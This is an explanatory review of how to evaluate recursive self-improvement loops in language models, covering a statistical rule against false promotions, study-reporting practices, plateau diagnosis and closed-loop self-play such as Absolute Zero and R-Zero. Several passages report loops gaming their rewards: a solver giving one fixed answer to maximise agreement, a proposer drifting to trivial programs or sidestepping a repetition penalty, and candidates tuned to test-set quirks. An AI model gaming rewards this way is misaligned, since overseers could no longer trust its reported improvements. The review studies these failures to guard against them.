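A fixed test set becomes less useful each time a loop uses it. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule, REUSE, that lets a loop use the same set repeatedly while limiting the chance of adopting any change that isn't a real improvement.

False promotions, meaning adopted changes that do not improve performance on the wider population of tasks, can come from three sources. Picking the best of several candidates favours the lucky ones. Testing over many rounds gives more opportunities for error. And once the improver has seen earlier results, it can write new candidates that suit the quirks of the test set. Standard corrections handle the first two sources but not the third, because they assume that the candidates were designed without using the test data.

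Under REUSE, the improver learns only which candidate, if any, won each round. It never sees scores or results on individual tasks, which limits how much it can learn about the test set. Suppose each round has eight candidates and the loop has adopted one change by the start of round 10. That change could be any of the eight candidates from any of the nine earlier rounds, so there are 72 possible histories. Each history determines the next candidates without further information from the test set. REUSE can therefore treat the problem as many ordinary tests and require enough evidence to cover them all.

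At round t, after p adopted changes and with K candidates per round, the error allowance for each comparison is

δ = α · w · v / (C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1))

Here α is the error allowance for the whole run, such as 5%, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds out of the previous t − 1. The weights w = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) divide the allowance so that the total never exceeds α.

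For tasks scored pass or fail, REUSE counts only those where the candidate and the current system get different results. If the candidate is no better, it should win at most half of these on average. A fair coin would land heads at least 60 times in 100 about 2.8% of the time, so a candidate that wins 60 of 100 such tasks would pass an ordinary 5% test. But with eight candidates and α at 5%, REUSE allows an error probability of at most 0.16% even in the first round, so it rejects the change.

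Sun and colleagues tested the rule with a language model that proposed changes to a program for classifying forest cover. They ran the experiment with 30 seeds, each for 200 rounds of up to eight proposals. They used a separate set of 50,000 examples to estimate whether each adopted change was a real improvement.

With a test set of 2,000 examples, a loop that always adopted the best-scoring candidate made 75 false promotions across the 30 runs, nearly 20% of its adopted changes. The highest rate among the methods compared was 20.7%. REUSE made no false promotions, but neither did a simpler rule that divided the error allowance evenly over all possible comparisons, so this experiment does not show that the correction for adaptive proposals was necessary. However, the simpler rule improved accuracy by only 2.35 points, against 7.02 for REUSE.

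The loop with 75 false promotions ultimately did just as well as REUSE, gaining 7.04 points. Its test set overstated the gain by about 0.43 points, or 0.15 with 10,000 examples. Selection did little damage here because the real gains were much larger than the noise. False promotions matter more when a claim rests on how many improvements a loop has made.

The guarantee makes small improvements harder to detect as the run gets longer. By their formulas, if two systems disagree on 10% of 2,000 tasks, REUSE can reliably detect an improvement of about 2.7 points in round 1, with eight candidates and α at 5%. By round 100, after three adopted changes, the improvement has to be about 6 points. A loop that still finds real gains of 3 points would then appear to have stopped improving, because the evaluator could not reliably detect them. With 10,000 tasks, the threshold at round 100 is again about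 2.7 points. Sun and colleagues argue that some growth in the threshold is unavoidable for rules of this kind. They have not yet tried REUSE on coding agents or on post-training.

### How often studies use these checks

To measure how often researchers run these checks, Chen and colleagues searched arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, up to 17 October 2026. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 described a working loop, evaluated it and claimed an improvement. In 90 of these, the researchers call their own loop recursive self-improvement. In the other 24, they use the idea only as motivation.

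For each study, they recorded 30 items, including how the researchers chose the test tasks, how many times they ran the loop, whether they compared improvers and whether the system changed its own evaluator. A language model first coded the studies from their full text. A human then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the model's answers. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which answers came from which coder, and sided with the human in 174 of them.

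Reliability varies a lot by item. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.87 for whether a study audited more than one run, but only 0.36 for whether its test tasks were unused for selection and 0.25 for whether it matched budgets. The rules were then clarified and the studies recoded, but no human has checked most of the individual codes outside the sample.

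| Check | 90 studies that call their loop recursive self-improvement | Human-coded sample |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 45% of 22 such studies |
| Two or more audited runs of the whole loop | 22% | 14% of 22 such studies |
| Comparison at a matched budget | 37% | 34% of all 29 eligible studies |

The 60% is probably too high. The share of studies with unused test tasks is 41% among all 29 eligible studies in the human-coded sample, including those that use the idea only as motivation, and 64% among the 85 studies outside the sample, which the model coded. The human-coded figures are also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 26% to 59% around the 41%. The gap between testing the final system and repeating the loop appears in both sets.

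More studies meet a looser standard. About 90% of those that call their loop recursive self-improvement test it at least partly beyond the development tasks. But 14 of the 90 also use those test tasks to choose something, such as which checkpoint to report, and another eight do not state how the tasks relate to the loop. Only 17 report a null control, although the human coding suggests that the census misses some. Only six combine audits across rounds, audited reruns and a matched budget.

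Recent haste does not seem to explain this, though 106 of the 173 records date from September or October 2026. Chen and colleagues also coded 20 established works that an earlier survey had chosen as representative, and found that 45% tested on tasks not used for selection, 25% audited more than one run and 20% matched budgets. Studies from September onwards do somewhat better than earlier ones on all of these checks, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

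In 24 of the 114 studies, the researchers' own experiments include development gains that an audit confirmed only partly or not at all. A-Evolve-Training, a system that automates post-training, reached record development scores without improving on its external target. In a separate controlled study that Chen and colleagues cite, however, 9 of 11 skills that a loop selected on validation tasks also improved test performance. The 24 cases are not a failure rate, because most studies report too little to reveal a mismatch. Only 10 of the other 90 give development and audit scores for the same rounds.

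## Telling saturation from slow growth in a short run

A loop can stop improving a few rounds after its gains have held up under a fresh audit and a rerun. Training is expensive, so many studies stop after a handful of rounds, often while the score is still rising. At that point, a loop that is about to stall and one that will keep improving slowly can have nearly identical scores.

### Two curves that agree for five rounds

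Two hypothetical loops both start at 40%. The first saturates, meaning that it approaches a limit, here 60%. Its score after t rounds is 60 − 20e^(−0.5t), so each round closes about 39% of the remaining distance to 60%. The second loop's score is 40 + 10.5 ln(1 + t), where ln is the natural logarithm. Its gains per round also shrink, but it has no limit and gains another 7.3 points each time 1 + t doubles.

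| Round | Saturating loop | Logarithmic loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 47.9 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 52.6 | 51.5 |
| 3 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 58.4 | 58.8 |
| 10 | 59.9 | 65.2 |
| 20 | 60.0 | 72.0 |

The two curves stay within 1.1 points of each other through round 5, and the saturating loop is ahead for the first four rounds. The logarithmic loop then leads by about 5 points at round 10 and 12 at round 20.

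A score on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points in this range, so the two loops' scores differ by at most half a standard error in the first five rounds. Suppose someone knows both formulas in advance and only has to say which loop produced the scores. To be right 95% of the time from the round 5 score alone, they would need a test of about 127,000 tasks. If they used the scores from all five rounds, with fresh tasks each time, they would still need about 9,300 tasks per round.

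Running the loop for longer takes far fewer test tasks. With 500 fresh tasks per round, we can use the scores from rounds 1 to 10 to correctly distinguish saturation from slow growth about 97% of the time. That is 5,000 tasks in total, compared with more than 46,000 for the five-round run.

In practice nobody knows the formulas, so researchers have to fit curves to the scores. An exponential curve drawn through the logarithmic loop's scores at rounds 0, 2 and 4 stays within half a point of the loop's scores through round 5, then levels off at 61.6%. The loop passes that limit at round 7.

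Noise makes early fits much worse. Three scores determine an exponential curve, and the saturating loop's first three (40, 47.9 and 52.6) correctly give a limit of 60%. But if the third score is one standard error too high, the predicted limit is 109%, which is impossible, and if it is one standard error too low, the limit is 52%.

In a fairer test, the researchers fit both curves to rounds 0 to 5 and record each curve's prediction for round 10 before looking at the round 10 score. For the logarithmic loop, the exponential curve above predicts 61.1%, and the true score is 65.2%. That 4.1-point gap is nearly two standard errors on a 500-task test and nearly four on a 2,000-task test.

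### What happened when researchers ran loops for longer

*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares three loops that train a language model on its own reasoning. The model first learns from 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It then gets about 8,000 more questions with known answers but no worked solutions. As in the arithmetic loop, each round trains on the model's own correct attempts, but here it also includes the 1,000 starting solutions and restarts from the original model.

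STaR, the simplest of the three, makes one attempt per question, and ReST-EM makes ten. HSIR, which Zhong and colleagues propose, also makes ten, but it recovers some failed attempts. If the model reached the right answer partway through a solution and then changed to a wrong one, HSIR cuts the solution off at the right answer and prompts the model for the final answer. It also discards correct solutions that are repetitive.

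These are the scores of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,273 medical exam questions:

| Loop | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 38.1% | 36.0% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| ReST-EM | 38.1% | 41.6% | 42.8% | 45.5% |
| HSIR | 38.1% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 46.6% |

When Zhong and colleagues extended the runs to five rounds, STaR and ReST-EM rose and then declined, while HSIR kept improving in smaller and smaller steps. This is not what one would extrapolate from the table, where ReST-EM's latest gain is more than twice its previous one and HSIR's latest gain is a single question. Zhong and colleagues suggest that STaR and ReST-EM overfitted to easy questions, which supply most of the correct solutions.

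They also take HSIR's shrinking gains as a sign that self-improvement training has an upper bound. That may be right, but gains shrink under logarithmic growth too. The standard error of one score on this test is about 1.4 points, larger than HSIR's gains in rounds 2 and 3, so two extra rounds can't show which it is.

*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer extension. A language model attempts the same problem repeatedly, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its prompt. The model itself never changes, and Tu and colleagues attribute the gains to reusing context rather than to true learning. This isn't strictly a learned loop, but it needs little enough compute to run for 50 iterations.

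Runs of three OpenAI models (GPT-5 mini, o4-mini and o3-mini) were extended from 20 iterations to 50. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the average gain was 16.7 points in the first 20 iterations and 2.2 in the next 30. On 200 problems from OmniMath, an olympiad-level benchmark, the average gains for the same periods were 21.2 and 3.5 points.

This slowdown is steeper than logarithmic. On OmniMath, a logarithmic curve that gained 21.2 points by iteration 20 would gain another 6.2 by iteration 50. The same calculation for AIME predicts a late gain of 4.9 points, compared with an actual gain of 2.2. The AIME result is weak evidence, since 2.2 points is less than one problem out of 30. The OmniMath result is stronger, but its late gain is still only about seven problems.

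The main results in this study also report the best score over all iterations. If the extension was scored the same way, some of the late gain may be a selection effect. Another model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reached some of its best scores as late as iteration 19, but this is weak evidence of continued improvement for the same reason. If a score is flat apart from noise, the best of 20 iterations has a 50% chance of falling in the second half of the run.

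### Three ceilings that look alike

A score can flatten because the benchmark leaves no room for improvement, because the system can't improve further with its current design, or because the loop is using too few resources per round. These causes need different remedies but produce curves that look the same.

A benchmark's ceiling shrinks the gains well before the score reaches 100%. Suppose a system's odds of solving a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) grow by 65% every round. Starting from even odds, its scores are 50%, 62%, 73%, 82%, 88%, 92% and 95%. The gains fall from 12 points to 3 even though the odds improve at a constant rate. On harder tasks, where the same system starts at 10%, the gains would grow through the fifth round.

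Models can also score near the top of some benchmarks with little ability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models' average best score was 81.0% when they had only their own feedback, and 99.5% when Tu and colleagues told them after each attempt whether their answer was right. Each question has four options, so a model with up to 20 attempts only has to rule out three wrong ones.

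The system's ceiling depends on how the loop is built. After three rounds, HSIR reached 46.6%, the same score as the same small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning for all the questions. Zhong and colleagues treat that score as an upper bound for this kind of training, but it was not the limit of the model or the test. A version of HSIR with preference learning, which trains the model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, reached 50.9% by round 3.

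Researchers can test whether a ceiling comes from poor feedback by making the feedback nearly perfect. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let a model retry each problem it got wrong up to ten times. After each failure, a second model that could see the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. They also calculated a target accuracy, the score the first model would get if it made full use of the feedback.

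Every model tested improved quickly for two to four attempts and then flattened out below its target. On the 2024 AIME problems, even the best models ended 15–25% short. Better feedback helped. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with detailed explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. So in this experiment, the plateau came partly from the feedback and partly from the model's failure to use it. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may use feedback better.

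A plateau caused by a small sampling budget is easy to mistake for the limit of the system. Suppose a model solves a certain question 5% of the time. With ten attempts, it has a 60% chance of never solving the question, which leaves the loop no correct solution to learn from. With 100 attempts, that chance is below 1%. In the medical experiments, a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, found no correct solution to more than 500 questions in ten attempts each. Some of these may have been too hard for it, but others may just have needed more attempts.

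The direct test is to raise the budget and see whether the plateau moves. Because extra rounds also use more compute, it helps to compare the loop with a single large round as well. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, one round of 30 attempts per question averaged 67.4% across three model sizes and two benchmarks, while three ReST-EM rounds of ten attempts averaged 69.7%. Repeating the loop therefore added about 2 points beyond the extra sampling.

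### Predicting the limit from early rounds

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025; a different paper from the one on REUSE) proposes a way to predict where a loop will stop from a few rounds, which would save a lot of computing. It starts from the observation that models are often better at picking a good answer than at writing one. In the paper's loop, a model writes several answers to each problem, scores them itself, drops the low scorers, and trains on the remaining answer it finds most probable after adjusting for length. As the model's ordinary answers catch up with its selected ones, it has less to learn from the selection.

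They measure both abilities by uncertainty, which is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to an answer. They treat lower uncertainty as greater capability. U_s is the uncertainty of an ordinary answer, U_v is that of a selected answer, and the gap is G = U_s − U_v. Both fall at rates that depend on a quantity E, which is larger when the gap is larger:

dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE

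Here α is greater than β, so the solver improves faster than the verifier and the gap closes. To solve the equations, they replace E with a straight line, kG − b, that matches it near the start of training. The solver's uncertainty then follows an exponential curve towards a limit:

U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − α/(α − β) × (G(0) − b/k)

For example, suppose the solver starts at 0.50 and the verifier at 0.30, α is twice β, and b/k is 0.10. The gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.10, the verifier ends at 0.20, and the solver ends at 0.50 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.30. In practice, developers would estimate these constants from a few early rounds and use them to decide how long to train.

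The main evidence is that exponential curves fit ten rounds of measured uncertainty well. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) was above 0.9 on two maths benchmarks and with two ways of scoring answers. But a high R² is a weak test here, because the curve is judged on the same rounds it was fitted to. An exponential curve through the made-up logarithmic loop's scores at rounds 0, 5 and 10 has an R² of about 0.99 over those ten rounds. The curve levels off at 68.4%, but the loop reaches that score at round 14 and keeps improving.

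The straight-line step is a bigger problem, because the limit depends on it. The paper assumes that E is zero only when the gap is zero, so the gap should keep closing towards zero. The leftover gap of b/k appears only because the straight line reaches zero before the gap does. Suppose E is proportional to G² instead. In the example above, the line that matches E at the start gives b/k = 0.10 and a final solver uncertainty of 0.30, while the true curve falls towards 0.10, more and more slowly. Someone extrapolating from the early rounds would mistake slow growth for saturation.

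For Phi-4-mini, the measured relation between the gap and its rate of change was nearly linear. This supports the approximation over the observed rounds, but the limit lies beyond them.

Another assumption is that uncertainty tracks ability. In most of the model and benchmark combinations, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell, with a correlation stronger than −0.8. For Phi-3.5-mini on the harder maths benchmark, though, the correlation was slightly positive, about 0.17. A model can become surer of its answers without getting more of them right. The strong correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, since any two quantities that change steadily over the same run will be correlated.

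α, β and k are also fixed in the equations, but a loop that trains the model may well change them as it runs. When the same paper compared versions of a one-billion-parameter model at different stages of training, its estimate of α was 146.3 for the least-trained version and 16.0 for the most-trained.

The formula also implies that, if the other constants stay the same, a model that starts out worse at solving but equally good at verifying ends up better at solving. In the example, raising the solver's starting uncertainty from 0.50 to 0.60 lowers its final uncertainty from 0.30 to 0.20. This is hard to believe and suggests that the formula shouldn't be used to compare different models.

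Even an accurate prediction would apply only to the loop as it stands. Llama-3.2-3B reached 49.2% on the harder maths benchmark by training on its own selected answers, and 53.5% when some answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, replaced them from the first round.

The gap between a model's selected answers and its ordinary ones may be more useful as a diagnostic than as a forecast. If a loop's score is flat and the selected answers are no better, the loop probably needs a better evaluator. If they are still clearly better, the loop has something left to learn from, and the problem is more likely the training or the budget. To check this properly, researchers would have to compare the answers by accuracy.

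### Measurements that leave room for growth

Some tests have no top score. Jiang and colleagues used a program to generate five-digit multiplication problems with worked solutions. The same program could in principle generate problems with longer and longer numbers. The score could be the largest number of digits at which a system gets half the problems right.

Before the run, the developers should fix a rule for adding levels, such as adding the next level whenever the system solves 80% of the current one. If they choose new tasks during the run, they may pick tasks that suit the loop, or supply judgement that the loop lacks, as Lenat did for AM. But a rule can't guarantee that a higher level requires new knowledge. An agent that writes a correct multiplication program can already solve every later level, so any further rise in its score is no more evidence of learning than the rising score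 of the program that prints longer and longer numbers.

The shape of the curve also depends on the horizontal axis. Suppose a loop gains 5 points every round, but each round costs twice as much as the one before, so the tenth costs 512 times as much as the first. The score is a straight line when plotted against rounds but close to logarithmic when plotted against money spent.

How efficient the method in Chain-of-Experience looks depends on what it is compared with. On AIME 2025, repeated attempts with the model's own feedback scored 83.8% and used about 108,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Repeated attempts without feedback used about as many tokens and scored 74.1%. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an older method that saves notes from earlier problems, scored 74.7% with about 11,000 tokens. Tu and colleagues say their method gives more accuracy per token than existing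 strategies. These figures support that claim for repeated attempts without feedback, but not for Dynamic Cheatsheet.

A loop can also improve by using fewer tokens when its accuracy has nearly stopped rising. Between rounds 2 and 3, HSIR's average accuracy across three model sizes and two benchmarks rose by only 0.65 points, but the average length of its answers fell from 950 tokens to 896. Measuring only accuracy would miss some of the improvement.

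Finally, developers can preregister a horizon by publishing in advance how many rounds they will run, which rounds they will audit and how large a gain they will count. This stops them from ending the run at a lucky peak or extending it until the score happens to rise. For the two made-up loops, developers could audit the systems from rounds 10 and 20 on the same 500 fresh tasks. The saturating loop gains 0.1 points over that interval and the logarithmic loop gains 6.8. With 10% disagreement between the two systems, the standard error is again 1.4 points, so the audit would distinguish the loops without any curve fitting.

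### Could a flat curve rise again?

A developer whose loop has flattened can always claim that it will improve again, and sometimes this is true. EURISKO and Wang's kitchen robot both improved after a period without progress. But in both cases a person ended the plateau, so these examples provide little evidence about whether a loop can recover by itself.

A flat stretch is also weaker evidence of saturation than it seems. If a new rise is equally likely in every round, ten flat rounds rule out only a chance above 26% per round, at the usual 95% confidence level. Thirty flat rounds rule out a chance above about 10%, which still allows a rise every 11 rounds or so. If the chance instead falls over time, as in Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theory, a flat stretch rules out even less.

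A developer's claim that a flat score reflects slow growth rather than saturation is much more convincing if they can show improvement in something the score depends on. Suppose a task has ten steps and all of them must succeed. If the success rate on each step rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. On a 500-task test, the first two scores would be about zero and three tasks, so the early progress would be almost invisible.

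A developer who expects this kind of rise can say so in advance, audit the individual steps while the total is still flat, and name the round by which the total should rise. If the steps improve but the total hasn't risen by then, the explanation has failed. Improving steps are a reason to run a loop longer, but both robot loops showed that they can't replace an audit of the whole task.

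## Improvement without fresh external data

One criterion for escaping the plateau is that audited gains continue over many rounds without fresh external data, meaning information that arrives after the loop starts and that the loop did not generate, such as human labels or new measurements. If people add a thousand new worked problems every week, the gains may depend on those problems, much as EURISKO's fleet depended on Lenat reviewing its output each morning.

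Several research groups describe their loops as "zero-data". Chen and colleagues use the term in their survey for self-play that starts with only a base model, which is a language model that has just finished its initial training on text. The label gives little information about what else the loop takes in.

### An account of inputs

To apply the criterion, we need a list of everything that reaches the loop and when it arrives:

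- Knowledge in the pretrained weights. A base model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, and a loop can draw on that for many rounds.
- Problems, such as the 1,000 word problems in the arithmetic loop.
- Labels, such as the known answers to those problems.
- Execution results, meaning whatever an interpreter, simulator or proof checker returns.
- Judgements from a stronger model.
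- Human repairs, including changes to prompts and thresholds between runs.

Researchers differ on which of these a self-improving loop may use. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, allow teacher models and outside verifiers as long as the loop runs without continuous human supervision. By that definition, a loop counts as self-improving even if a stronger model grades all its work.

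Execution results are the easiest input to overlook. Suppose a model writes a short Python program that adds up the digits of 2^20, and predicts that it will print 28. The interpreter prints 31. No human wrote the problem or the answer, so this loop is "zero-data" in the usual sense. But the interpreter has supplied a correct label that the model could not produce itself, and it can supply 100,000 more the same way.

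Whether this counts as fresh external data depends on what the program can access. If the interpreter runs on a sealed computer, its output follows from the program and the rules of Python, which the developers supplied at the start. If the program can read a web page or a thermometer, it can bring in new facts.

### The argument that a closed loop cannot gain

A simple argument suggests that no closed loop could ever meet the criterion:

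1. A closed loop computes everything it trains on from its own starting state.
2. Computation cannot add information.
3. A system needs more information to get better at its tasks.
4. So a closed loop cannot get better at its tasks.

Premise 1 is true by definition. The loop may use random numbers, but these carry no information about the tasks.

Premise 2 is a theorem in Claude Shannon's information theory. Suppose W is some fact about the world, X is what the loop knows at the start, and the loop computes Y from X alone. Then I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X), where I is the mutual information from Zhu and Van Roy's definition. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints an object, gives nearly the same result. If a short program runs for a year and prints a terabyte, the program is still a short description of that terabyte.

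Premise 3 is the one that fails. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that both theories assume an observer with unlimited computing power. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position. A list of those moves would add nothing for an observer who could work through every possible game, but it would be extremely valuable to everyone else.

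Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. For some data X, they look for the model P, among those the observer can run, that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the average surprise of the data under that model. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the best model, and it represents the structure that this observer can learn. The remaining surprise looks like noise to the observer.

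Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few simple rules. If it runs long enough, the grid produces gliders, small shapes that travel across it. An observer who can simulate every cell doesn't need the concept of a glider, but one who can't will predict the grid much better after learning it, even though gliders aren't part of the rules.

The argument is partly right, because a sealed loop can work out the consequences of the information it has but can't discover facts that don't follow from it, such as the melting point of a new alloy. Lenat's program in a Newtonian simulator would never find Einstein's laws for the same reason. So the argument matters a lot for a loop that does medicine and much less for one that does mathematics.

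The answer to premise 3 also shows a gap in Zhu and Van Roy's definition. An agent that knows the rules of Go has no unknown facts to learn, so the bit-equivalent of even perfect play is zero. If we require a loop's gains to keep depending on things it did not know before, those things must include consequences of what it already knew that it had not yet worked out.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

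Board games show that improvement without fresh external data can be large. In self-play, a program trains by competing against itself. The idea goes back at least to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats as the classic case. DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random play and the rules, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi.

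AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimated chance of winning. Before each move, the program runs a tree search that simulates many possible continuations. The search mostly explores moves that the network rates highly or that it has examined little, and it uses the results to revise its evaluation of each move.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search finds that A loses a large group of stones a few moves later, so it chooses B. After the game, training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimated chances of winning towards the actual result. In the next game, the search starts from better estimates and can find even better moves.

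The search therefore usually gives the network stronger play than its own to learn from, however strong the network has become. DeepMind reported that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. It matched the version that beat Ke Jie after 21 days and surpassed every earlier version by day 40. It also beat the Lee Sedol version by 100 games to 0, which is an independent test because that version played no part in its training.

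AlphaGo Zero received no fresh external data during those 40 days, but it had the rules of Go from the start. The rules specified every legal move and the exact position it led to, and they determined the winner of every finished game without error and with very little computation. Self-play also guaranteed an opponent of the right strength. AlphaGo Zero is therefore a good positive control, because it shows that a closed loop can improve for weeks, well past human level, when it has a complete and exact simulator of its task.

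Self-play doesn't always improve language models. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), models negotiated with copies of themselves over several rounds of training. They improved a lot when the game rewarded cooperation, but very little when it was strictly competitive, like Go, because they overfitted to playing themselves.

### Absolute Zero and the interpreter

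Every game of Go produces new positions, which serve as new problems. In most language-model self-play, a proposer has to write the problems for a solver to attempt. The two are often the same model with different prompts. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, trains both.

*CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common reward for the proposer, 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The formula applies only when s is strictly between 0 and 1. If the solver gets a task right in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.75. This is meant to keep the tasks hard but possible.

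Absolute Zero (2025) applies this design to code. Every task involves a program, an input and an output. The solver sees two and has to supply the third, which a Python interpreter checks. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that Absolute Zero's developers found the proposer tended to drift towards trivial programs such as f(x) = x. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that its proposer wrote harder questions as training went on, but that the model's outputs also became less varied, which leaves it less to explore.

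Liu and colleagues accept that self-play creates no new Shannon information, and argue that a loop will keep improving only if its data contains more learnable structure in each round. They estimated this structure, called epiplexity, over several iterations of a small run modelled on Absolute Zero. The estimate fluctuated instead of rising, and the solver got worse. They call the run diagnostic, and the measure is too new to have been widely validated. Their requirement also looks too strong, because a loop with the same amount to learn in every round would keep improving.

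In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of what the interpreter contributes. In the Absolute Zero design, the interpreter admits only proposed programs that run and print the same thing twice, and it supplies the correct outputs used for rewards. Pu and colleagues switched these two functions on and off separately and measured how often the model correctly predicted a program's output. The untrained model did so about 14% of the time.

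| Interpreter filters the programs | Interpreter's outputs used for rewards | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, for proposer and solver | 71% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes, for proposer and solver | 0.2% |
| No | No | 0.7% |

In the 67% run, the solver's reward was the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer, right or wrong. The interpreter's only feedback was whether each program was usable. The loop learned with this feedback and collapsed without it.

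Without the filter, the loop failed in two ways. When agreement was the reward, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, which is easiest on programs with no clear answer. When the interpreter's outputs were the reward, the pool filled with programs whose output changes from run to run, such as one that prints an unordered set of words, so a correct prediction depended partly on luck.

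When Pu and colleagues let 5% of the bad programs through the filter, the gap between the solver's agreement and its real accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on the validation tasks collapsed only at much higher leak rates, so a developer who watched only the validation score would have missed the problem at first. Even with a perfect filter, the loop plateaued, which they attribute to the proposer running out of new kinds of problem.

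### R-Zero and its collapse

R-Zero, also from 2025, works without an interpreter. Its solver attempts each proposed maths question several times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The proposer gets the highest reward when exactly half the attempts give that answer. If five of ten attempts answer 12 and the rest scatter, the question gets the highest reward and the loop trains the solver to answer 12. The loop has no way to detect the error if the correct answer is 14.

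This loop is almost entirely closed, since its information comes from the pretrained weights and the developers' design. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, reran it for ten rounds on the small model Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 46.2% to 49.1% by round 3, then fell to 34.6% by round 10.

To look for the cause, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, judge a sample of 200 questions from each round. The share of valid questions, meaning those with clear definitions and enough information to solve them, fell from 76.5% in round 1 to 39.5% in round 5. Among the round 5 questions that R-Zero selected for training, only 27.6% were valid.

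The selection made things worse because R-Zero favors questions that the solver answers inconsistently. Hard questions cause inconsistent answers, but so do broken ones. If a question asks when a train arrives but omits its speed, the solver will guess different speeds and get different answers, so the question will seem suitably hard.

Li and colleagues tested whether the invalid questions did any harm by training the model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and then on the same set after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired those 507. The model scored 46.5% with the original set and 49.9% with the repaired one. This is good evidence that bad questions lower accuracy, but the repair also brought a stronger model's knowledge into the training data, so some of the gain may come from that.

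The questions also became repetitive. The five most common types of question made up 17% of a sample in round 1 and 69% by round 5. R-Zero penalises repetition by comparing wording, which is easy to get around. It sorted the most common type in round 5 into 22 clusters because the questions used different words and numbers.

By round 10, the solver's most common answer was correct for only 2% of the valid questions in the sample, so the loop was training on its own mistakes.

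### Attempts to keep the loop going

Two papers from 2026 attribute the collapse to repetition. *OCNR* describes a loop whose proposer drifts back to problems that the solver has already trained on. It adds a detector, trained on all the earlier problems, that lowers the reward for problems that are too familiar. Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-Diverse* that R-Zero's questions only look varied. R-Zero penalizes repetition only within a single batch, so the proposer can cycle through the same few patterns across rounds.

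Li and colleagues reran both methods over five rounds and found peak scores of 49.6% for OCNR and 49.8% for R-Diverse, against 49.1% for R-Zero. On a second model, OCNR's peak was slightly below R-Zero's. But comparing peaks is a poor test of methods that mainly aim to prevent the later decline.

The paper's own method, R-Quest, adds checks on the validity and novelty of questions. Before the loop starts, the solver learns to answer "invalid" to broken questions. During the loop, it attempts each new question nine times, and R-Quest drops the question if most attempts reject it. To check novelty, a frozen copy of the base model compares the question with eight others from the same batch. A question has about a 43% chance of passing if 10% of the batch is of the same type, and about a 6% chance if 30% is.

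R-Quest reached its highest score, 51.9%, in round 10, and it scored above R-Zero's best in every round. Of the language-model runs documented here, this is the longest in which the gains held up. Two thirds of its 17.3-point lead over R-Zero in round 10, which Li and colleagues emphasise, comes from R-Zero falling below its starting score.

Comparing R-Quest's rounds with each other is more useful. It reached 51.6% within five rounds, so about 95% of its total gain came in the first half of the run. The remaining 0.3 points are too small to count as progress, since scores fluctuate from round to round. By this measure, R-Quest prevented the collapse and then stayed roughly level.

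R-Quest also needed outside help. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the questions that taught the solver to recognise invalid ones, and R-Quest mixes a fixed 10% share of these examples back into training every round. The questions came from five rounds of R-Zero, so the researchers had already seen one loop fail and used its failures as training material. Li and colleagues correctly say that R-Quest makes no further calls to a stronger model once it is running, but its training still includes the stronger model's judgements.

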